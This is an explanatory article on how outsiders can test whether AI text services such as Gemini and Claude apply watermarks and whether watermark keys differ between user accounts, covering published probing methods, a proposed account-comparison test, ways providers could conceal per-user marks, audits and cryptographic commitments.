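In *Can Watermarked LLMs Be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) proposed a single test called Water-Probe. It uses two questions with similar answers, such as one asking for a populous country and another for a country with a large land area. Before answering, the model must write a meaningless phrase such as "D seven tiger", which fills the context and so determines the seed for the answer.

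Water-Probe tests whether changing the phrase before a model's answer shifts its choice of country in the same way for two questions. For example, the model might name India more often than China after "D seven tiger", but China more often after "K four cat". If a watermark caused the switch, it should appear with both questions. Water-Probe ranks the countries by how often the model names them after each phrase, calculates how the ranks change between phrases, and measures how similar the changes are for the two questions. A similarity of 1 means the ranks change in the same way. Without a watermark, the changes are mostly sampling noise, so the similarity should be near 0.

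The main experiment used 50 phrases with 200 samples each on nine open models. Average similarity was 0.03 without a watermark, 0.42 with green lists and 0.85 with Aaronson's rule. This version of the test missed watermarks that use a fixed list of random numbers, because the phrase does not determine the starting place in the list. In a second version, the model makes up the phrase. Two responses that begin with the same phrase probably used the same starting place, so the tester can group them. With this version, average similarity for the two fixed-list watermarks rose to 0.42 and 0.73. On Llama2-7B, the first version gave stable results from 1,000 samples, while the second needed at least 10,000.

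The gap between marked and unmarked models is wide, but Liu and colleagues estimated the normal variation from only three repetitions, too few to turn a z-score into a reliable p-value. Their main experiment covered eight watermarks but did not include SynthID-Text.

Water-Probe also can't detect a watermark that uses one green list for everything, because changing the phrase doesn't change the list. For this case, Liu and colleagues compare the service with other language models, but ordinary differences between the models' preferences can look like a watermark. When they compared an unmarked Llama2-7B with GPT-2, the z-score was 14, above their threshold of 10 for high confidence.

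A provider can make Water-Probe less effective by pairing each key with an inverse key that has the opposite effect and choosing between them at random for each response. With one such pair, the similarity measured by the first version of Water-Probe fell from 0.42 to 0.05. The second version still detected the pair, but with eight keys the similarity it measured fell to 0.16, or 0.07 with longer made-up phrases. However, this defense also made the watermark easier to remove by paraphrasing.

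All these methods test a service. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents TTP-Detect, which instead tests a particular text without the key. It uses a second language model to help measure how closely the text resembles watermarked output, so it suits services already known to use a watermark.

### SynthID-Text and Gemini

The green-list test also works on SynthID-Text because its tournament, like a green list, favours different words after different contexts. On a Gemma-7B model that Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked themselves, the median p-value over 100 runs was 0.000 to three decimal places. The run of digits had to match the context width exactly. With a longer run, the context just before the fruit repeats the one a token earlier, so SynthID-Text does not apply the watermark at the position that the test measures.

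ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* found no reliable evidence of a watermark in Gemini 1.5's API. This agreed with Google's statement at the time that only the Gemini app and website used the watermark. The researchers did not test the app or website because neither is suitable for sending thousands of similar prompts.

### Has anyone detected Claude's watermark?

No published test has conclusively shown from outside that Claude's text carries a watermark, but one from November 2026 found suggestive evidence. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) began with the green-list test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Nine of the ten initial versions of the test found nothing, and the tenth was uninformative because the model almost always chose the same fruit. These runs used only 5 to 13 samples per combination, but that was enough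 to detect SynthID-Text on a small open model.

One possible explanation is that Claude's watermark counts contexts in the prompt as already used. This rule would avoid marking text that the model copies from the user, but it would also switch the mark off after the copied digits, where the test measures it. When Desyatirikov added the rule to the open model, the statistic fell from 9 to 1, the same as without a watermark, although the mark was still active elsewhere.

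Attempts to avoid copying created new problems. When the prompt described the number, for example as "twelve copies of the digit 3", even an unmarked open model associated certain digits with certain fruits. In another design, the prompt asked for two lines with either the same number or different numbers. This test gave positive results for both Fable and Haiku 4.5, although Haiku 4.5 had no watermark at the time. The wording of the request had changed the models' choices. Fable picked bananas first in 42% of responses to one version and 13% to the other.

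The final design shows a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asks the model to write it without spaces before choosing a fruit, which creates a context that is not in the prompt. Nine versions of the number differ only in the last digit, and this difference should have little effect on the choice of fruit. In September, Fable chose kiwis in about 70% of responses when the last digit was 1 or 2, but in only about 20% when it was 3, 5 or 6. The planned test gave a p-value of 0.0005.

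Even so, Desyatirikov's verdict was inconclusive. Fable's safety filter refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits more often than others. Uneven refusals could create a false pattern, so the plan, fixed in advance, ruled out a positive verdict in that case. The result also depended on how the noise was estimated, since the alternative method gave a p-value of 0.055.

By November, Anthropic had added watermarks to two older models that had served as unmarked controls, so Desyatirikov repeated the test on them and on two newer models. The spread in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest shares of the model's most common fruit across the digits, after adjusting for differences between openings. The correlation measures how closely each model's preference for kiwis followed Fable's pattern across the nine digits.

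| Model | Month | Listed as watermarked | Spread (percentage points) | Correlation with Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 57 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 7 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 39 | 0.89 |

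The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence of a watermark. The prompts were identical and the model refused none of them, yet a pattern like Fable's appeared after Anthropic had listed the model as watermarked. A natural preference for certain fruits would have appeared in September too. This inference holds only if Anthropic changed nothing else that affected the model's choices.

The formal test results are weaker. Sonnet 5's p-value was 0.016, which missed the planned threshold of 0.01. Sonnet 5.5 met the detection rule, but its test was exploratory. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear pattern, perhaps partly because it copied the long number correctly in only 46% of responses. A large spread doesn't prove that a model is watermarked, since Qwen3-8B, an open model without a watermark, had a spread of 59 points in the same test.

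A watermark is still the most likely explanation for the similar patterns in four Claude models. It would mean that those models share keys, at least for the requests Desyatirikov sent.

### Watermarks designed to be undetectable

The tests work because an outsider can make the sampler reuse the same seed. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a watermark that prevents this. The model starts each response without a watermark. Once its random choices have accumulated enough entropy, the sampler uses that stretch of text as the seed for the rest.

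If the opening has 128 bits of entropy, two responses will almost never share it. At the 3.4 bits per token that Li and colleagues measured on a small model, an opening reaches 128 bits after about 38 tokens. An outsider would need on the order of 2⁶⁴ responses, or 18 billion billion, before two openings were likely to match. Dictating the opening to the model does not help, because the opening then has almost no entropy and does not activate the watermark.

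Gloaguen and colleagues did not run their tests on this design, which they consider impractical so far, mainly because it generates text slowly. They tested a simpler compromise that applies Aaronson's rule only when the preceding few tokens have enough entropy. As they raised the required entropy, their test lost power faster than the provider's own detector did. A provider could therefore make its watermark harder for outsiders to find, but its own detector would also become somewhat weaker.

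### What a negative result shows

A negative result rules out only the watermarks that the test would probably have detected, which can be few. In the Claude experiments, the original test found nothing on a model whose provider says it is marked. All these tests could also miss a watermark of an unknown type or one that uses a new key for every request. The result applies only to the version of the service that the researchers tested, so a test of Gemini's programming interface does not show whether its app uses a watermark.

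Sending more requests does not always make a watermark easier to detect. On an open model with a one-round tournament, the green-list test detected the watermark in 7% of trials with 100 samples per combination and in only 13% with 1,000. With two rounds, it succeeded in every trial with just ten samples. The test compares the effect of the digits with the variation between openings, and extra samples do not remove that variation, so a weak watermark can stay below the threshold however many requests the tester sends.

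To make a negative result informative, researchers can run the same prompts on an open model with a known watermark and report the weakest mark they can detect. But the real service might handle copied text or split numbers into tokens differently, so a test that works on the open model may fail on the service. The provider's own detector would be a more direct check. Desyatirikov has asked for access to Anthropic's detector, which could show whether the responses carry a mark, but not whether the mark caused the pattern in the fruit choices.

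## How could outsiders tell whether the watermark differs from user to user?

The tests for a hidden watermark look for word choices that depend on the preceding tokens. To learn whether the mark identifies users, an outsider has to check whether that dependence differs between accounts. The same prompt should produce a word such as "plums" equally often in every account if all customers share a key, but much more often in some accounts than in others if each account has its own key.

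### Telling accounts apart without a key

Aremu and colleagues tested key holders, who could trace texts to 16 simulated users, and an observer who had no keys or detector, only texts whose source was known. The observer used these texts to train BERT-Base, a small language model often used to classify text, to predict which user a new text came from.

Each of the 16 users had a separate green-list key, with γ at one half, a bonus of 2 and a context width of one. All of them used the same prompts, so the classifier could not identify users by subject matter, and the test texts came from prompts not used in training. The classifier's accuracy rose from 11.3% with 100 training texts per user to 73.0% with 4,000, compared with 6.25% for guessing. With 4,000 training texts per user, the right user was among the classifier's top three choices for 90% of the test texts.

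Two controls show that the classifier had learned the effects of the keys. Accuracy stayed near chance both when the texts carried no watermark and when all 16 users shared one key.

At a context width of one, a key makes certain pairs of neighbouring words more likely, and common pairs recur often enough in thousands of texts for a classifier to learn them. With a four-token context, which Google DeepMind's researchers generally used for SynthID-Text, most contexts rarely recur in ordinary writing, so a classifier has much less to learn from. Aremu and colleagues did not vary the context width. They suspect that watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities are harder to learn, but they did not test this either. Key holders could attribute text watermarked with SynthID-Text. The experiment without keys covered only green lists for text and one image watermark, so it does not show that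 outsiders could recognise individual Claude users.

Another version of the classifier had to pick out one user's texts from those of the other 15. It flagged all 100 of that user's texts, but also 48 of the 1,500 others, or 3.2%. If the user had written one text in a thousand, only about 3% of the flagged texts would be theirs.

An outsider could run this experiment on a commercial service by opening 16 accounts, sending the same prompts from each and training a classifier on the answers. Accuracy well above chance on new prompts would show that the accounts' texts differ. But the largest version of the experiment used 64,000 training texts, and even that many might not reveal a watermark with a wide context.

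### A direct comparison between accounts

An outsider can get a clearer answer from far fewer requests by fixing the preceding tokens and counting the model's choices for a single word. The test below is a new, unpublished design, and its sample sizes are calculated rather than measured. Its prompts come from the green-list test by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which the model repeats a sentence ending in a run of digits and then adds a fruit.

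1. The tester finds two fruits that the model picks about equally often after the digits.
2. Two accounts send the same prompt many times, taking turns and starting a new conversation each time.
3. The tester counts how often each account gets "plums".
4. The tester repeats this with other digits, which provide new contexts.

Suppose the service uses a green-list watermark with γ = 0.5 and a bonus of 2, and the unmarked model picks "plums" and "limes" equally often. For any key and context, each word has a 50% chance of being green. There is a 1/2 chance that both words have the same colour, in which case the bonus changes nothing and "plums" stays at 50%. There is a 1/4 chance that only "plums" is green, which raises its share to 88%, and a 1/4 chance that only "limes" is green, which lowers the share of "plums" to 12%.

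The table shows how often each combination occurs when two accounts have independent keys.

| | Ben's account: 12% | Ben's account: 50% | Ben's account: 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna's account: 12%** | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| **Anna's account: 50%** | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| **Anna's account: 88%** | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The two accounts agree in 3/8 of contexts (1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16) and differ in the other 5/8. In four fifths of the contexts where they differ, one account is at 50% and the other is at 88% or 12%, a gap of 38 percentage points.

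Ten contexts give ten chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall chance at 1%, the tester allows each comparison 0.1%, which requires a z-score of 3.29. The number of requests per account in each context is then

n = [3.29√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accounts' true shares, p̄ is their average, and b sets the chance of noticing the difference. With shares of 88% and 50% and b = 1.9, which gives a 97% chance, n is about 75. A typical result would be 66 "plums" out of 75 in one account and 38 out of 75 in the other.

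Testing ten contexts on two accounts takes 1,500 one-line requests, which would cost less than a dollar at the prices Gloaguen and colleagues assumed for their tests. If the accounts have separate keys, the chance that their results match in all ten contexts is (3/8)¹⁰, or about 1 in 18,000.

An identity mark may be harder to find if it shares the text with a general one. In Fu and Russell's Dual Watermark, for example, only half of the positions carry the identity mark, so two accounts differ in 5/16 of contexts. If a tester tries 19 contexts, there is a 99.9% chance that the accounts differ in at least one. At 75 requests per account in each context, the test takes 2,850 requests. The stricter correction for 19 comparisons slightly lowers the chance of detecting a given 38-point gap, to 96%.

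The same calculation works for position allocation, in which each context carries one digit of the account number.

| Design | Share of contexts in which two accounts differ | Contexts for a 99.9% chance of at least one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys at every position | 5/8 | 8 |
| Separate keys at half of the positions | 5/16 | 19 |
| Position allocation, unrelated account numbers | 1/4 | 25 |
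| Position allocation, 32-bit numbers that differ in one digit | 1/64 | 439 |

More accounts also help. If five accounts have separate keys at every position, all five agree in only about 3% of contexts.

The choice of words matters as much as the number of requests. If the unmarked model picks "plums" 90% of the time, the bonus can raise its share only to 98.5%, and it would take about 400 requests per account to tell the two shares apart. The tester also has to check that the word choices are balanced within each context. Desyatirikov found a list of fruits that looked balanced overall, but Claude Fable almost always chose the same fruit within a given context.

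### Adapting the test to Claude

The same test works for SynthID-Text, but the number of requests needed depends on the number of tournament rounds. With one round and two equally likely words, an account's share of "plums" is 25%, 50% or 75%, and telling 75% from 50% takes about 200 requests per account. With dozens of rounds, one of the words almost always wins in a given context. Two keys would then either agree or produce opposite answers, so a few dozen requests would be enough. Answers also became more uniform in Desyatirikov's experiments with the open model, where the most common fruit in each context made up an average of 72% of answers without a watermark and 89% with a nine-round tournament.

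The best published prompt for Claude is Desyatirikov's number with spaces between its digits. It avoids text that Claude copies, where the watermark may be off.

Desyatirikov used this prompt to compare models, not accounts. If Anthropic had given the researcher's account its own key and used that key for every model, the four Claude models would still have shown similar patterns.

A second researcher could therefore send the same prompts to Sonnet 5 from another account. Desyatirikov's test used 2,304 requests, or 256 for each of the nine final digits. With that many from each account, a gap of about 15 percentage points at any digit would be statistically significant. The two accounts' patterns should match closely if they share a key and differ if they don't, apart from any similarity due to the model's natural preferences, which were weak in Sonnet 5 before it had a watermark. Both accounts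 should be tested on the same day, because if new answers were compared with the stored ones from November, a change of key could look like a difference between users.

### What else could make two accounts differ

Comparing two accounts removes one of the main problems in testing for a watermark, which is that a model's ordinary word choices can be mistaken for one. A model's tendency to pick certain fruits after certain digits should be the same in both accounts, so it cannot create a difference between them. This only holds if both accounts reach the same model under the same conditions.

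Providers often try out new model versions on some of their customers, and two versions could differ in their usual word choices in a way that looks like different keys. Testing is safest through the API, with an exact model version specified and the same sampling settings for every account. In a chat app, the tester should also turn off memory, remove custom instructions, and use the same language, location and subscription plan for every account. The API and the app need separate tests because an identity mark could be present in one and not the other.

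The tester also has to compare each account with itself. Anna's account sends two interleaved sets of the same prompts, and so does Ben's. If the outputs from one account's two sets differ as much as Anna's outputs differ from Ben's, the cause is probably drift in the service or uneven routing between servers. The tester needs several pairs of accounts because any one account could have an unusual setting. Some pairs should come from the same organisation and others from different organisations, since a provider could assign keys per person or per organisation.

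Watermarks that store contexts from earlier requests are another complication. Gloaguen and colleagues consider both a memory shared by all users and a separate one for each user. With separate memories, an account that had already used a context could give unmarked answers while a new account gave marked ones, even if both had the same key. Testers should therefore send the same test prompts in the same order from each account. The published version of SynthID-Text does not have this problem.

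If an apparent difference survives these checks, the tester can repeat it with new opening words and fresh requests. A watermark that depends only on the key and the digits should shift the choice in the same direction after "I bought" and "I ate". If one account's responses favour plums after every set of digits, personalisation is a better explanation than a user-specific watermark.

Another possible check uses the older Claude models whose watermark, according to Anthropic, may be unreliable when sampling settings are changed. If the outputs of two accounts differed at the default temperature but not at another, that would suggest the watermark caused the difference. It would not be proof, because temperature also changes how the model chooses words.

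### How a provider could hide the difference

In the simplest designs, an external test can distinguish a shared key from separate customer keys. Aremu and colleagues' classifier worked with separate keys and failed with a shared one, and the direct comparison uses the same difference. Nemecek and colleagues' conclusion that no external test can distinguish the two in any design is therefore too pessimistic. But they are right that an outsider can't prove the absence of an identity mark, because a provider could hide one in several ways.

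A provider could secretly give a few people keys of their own while most customers got the shared key. If it targeted one account in a thousand, researchers with ten random accounts would have a 99% chance of missing all the targets. A journalist who suspected targeting could compare their own account with several new ones. However, the provider might recognise thousands of near-identical questions as a test and switch to the shared key while it was running. More varied prompts would make the test harder to recognise but also harder to analyse.

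If a provider changes all its keys every day, a tester can still compare two accounts by alternating requests between them. The comparison is harder if the key changes with every response. With the paired inverse keys that Liu and colleagues proposed, a word's share of 88% under one key and 12% under the other averages out to 50%, the same as without a watermark. A provider could give each account its own pair. This would double the number of keys to search, which in the green-list example requires only about ten extra tokens of text.

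A tester could then ask for two choices in one answer. Suppose Anna's key favours "plums" after one set of digits and "dates" after another, while its inverse favours the alternatives. Each word still appears half the time, but 79% of Anna's answers contain either both of these words or neither. For Ben's account, the figure might be 50% or 21%. The provider could hide this pattern too by giving each account a larger pool of keys, but its own detector would then have more keys to try.

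Two accounts opened one after the other might have numbers that differ only in the last digit. Under position allocation, the tester would then need hundreds of contexts to find a difference, so accounts opened months apart are a better choice. An error-correcting code would make the difference easier to find, because it turns similar account numbers into codewords that differ in several places.

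With the undetectable watermark designed by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, a provider could give each user a separate key without creating any measurable difference between accounts, because a tester cannot make the sampler reuse a seed. Han and Hashimoto (2026) point out in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* that such a watermark is hidden only from people without the key. The provider could still recognise every user.

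A repeatable difference between accounts would be strong evidence of an identity mark. Finding no difference would count against a simple identity mark, but only if the output from both accounts depended clearly on the digits, and in the same way. If neither account's output depended on the digits, the watermark may have been switched off for the text tested.

### What access to the detector would add

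Researchers with access to Claude's detector could submit long texts from many accounts and see whether it recognises all of them. If it does, the texts all carry a watermark from Anthropic, but the watermark could still differ from account to account, because the detector could try every account's key and report only that Claude was involved.

A detector that scores each token would reveal more, because researchers could compare its scores with the words that each account favoured in the direct test. If the shared key explained the preferences in every account, those choices would show little sign of another mark. If the accounts differed in ways the scores did not explain, a second key would be a likely cause. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) note in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that a detector that returns only a p-value for the complete text is nearly as informative,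 because a user can remove one token and see how much the p-value changes.

Most providers keep their detectors private for fear that attackers would use them to remove or forge marks. As a compromise, Milis and colleagues propose using two keys and publishing one. The sampler picks one of the keys at random for each token, so anyone can detect the public half of the mark while the provider keeps the other half for its own investigations. This would not show outsiders whether the mark identifies users, because the private key could differ from account to account without changing the public detector's results.

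### Audits, key commitments and proofs

An independent audit could answer the question directly. The auditor would need to establish how many keys exist, how the software chooses one for each request, who can change them, and whether the live servers run the code under review. Inspecting a key would not be enough, because a key assigned to one customer would look like any other random number. The auditor would also need to check whether account details reach the sampler in any other way, for example as a number used in the seed.

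Nemecek and colleagues note that companies already undergo audits of key management in other areas of security, but no accredited body audits it for AI watermarks. An audit would also describe only the period it covered. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) suggests that the value of watermarks for surveillance could become the economic incentive for deploying them widely. A provider that uses one shared key today might later have a reason to switch to separate keys for each user, so audits would have to be repeated or unannounced.

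A key commitment would let outsiders detect some changes to the key. The provider combines its key with a random number, hashes the combination and publishes the hash. Nobody can work out the key from the hash, and the provider cannot later find a different key that fits it. An auditor who sees the key can confirm that it is the one the provider committed to. This would show that the provider had fixed a particular key by a certain date, but not that the sampler used that key for every customer or that it used no other key.

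To close that gap, a provider could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. For a given response, the provider would prove that every token follows from the committed key, the preceding tokens and the model's probabilities. The proof would have to cover the model as well as the sampler, because a green-list bonus changes the model's scores, and the provider could add an identity mark at that step. It would also have to cover any remaining random numbers, since the provider could choose them to encode an account. Producing such a proof for a large model would take a lot of computing.

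Anthropic's public descriptions of Claude's watermark, which deny that it identifies users, mention neither a key commitment nor such a proof.

Researchers have designed text watermarks that embed a digital signature, which anyone can verify with a public key but only the provider can create. According to Milis and colleagues, no such design is yet both fast and robust to editing. Some need an unbroken stretch of the original text, and others are impractical to create when the text is predictable. Even a perfect version would show only that the shared mark is present, and the remaining word choices could still carry a mark identifying the user.

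### A watermark that reveals little even to key holders

Another approach limits what a single text can reveal, whoever holds the key. Han and Hashimoto's watermark treats each complete response as green or red. The sampler returns every green response but returns a red one only with probability e^(−ε), and otherwise generates another. The privacy setting ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the mark. At ε = 1, the sampler keeps 37% of red responses and needs about 1.5 attempts per answer.

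Under any key, a response is then at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without the watermark, and at least e^(−ε) times as likely. One text can therefore raise the probability that a particular key was used by a factor of at most e^(2ε), which is 7.4 at ε = 1. If a million users each had their own key, a match could raise the probability that a text came from a particular user from one in a million to at most about seven in a million. An investigator would need at least seven texts known to come from the same person to come close to identifying that person.

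The drawback is that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular text carries the mark, so the design would probably not serve the EU's aim of making individual texts detectable. Han and Hashimoto intend it for estimating how much of a large collection is AI-generated. In their tests on web text with ε = 1, the estimates were typically off by about four percentage points.

Comparing accounts directly would still detect separate keys in this design. If two one-line answers were equally likely without the watermark, an account would give the first one 27%, 50% or 73% of the time, depending on its key. A difference between accounts would therefore show that their keys differ, but not how much text the provider would need to identify a user.
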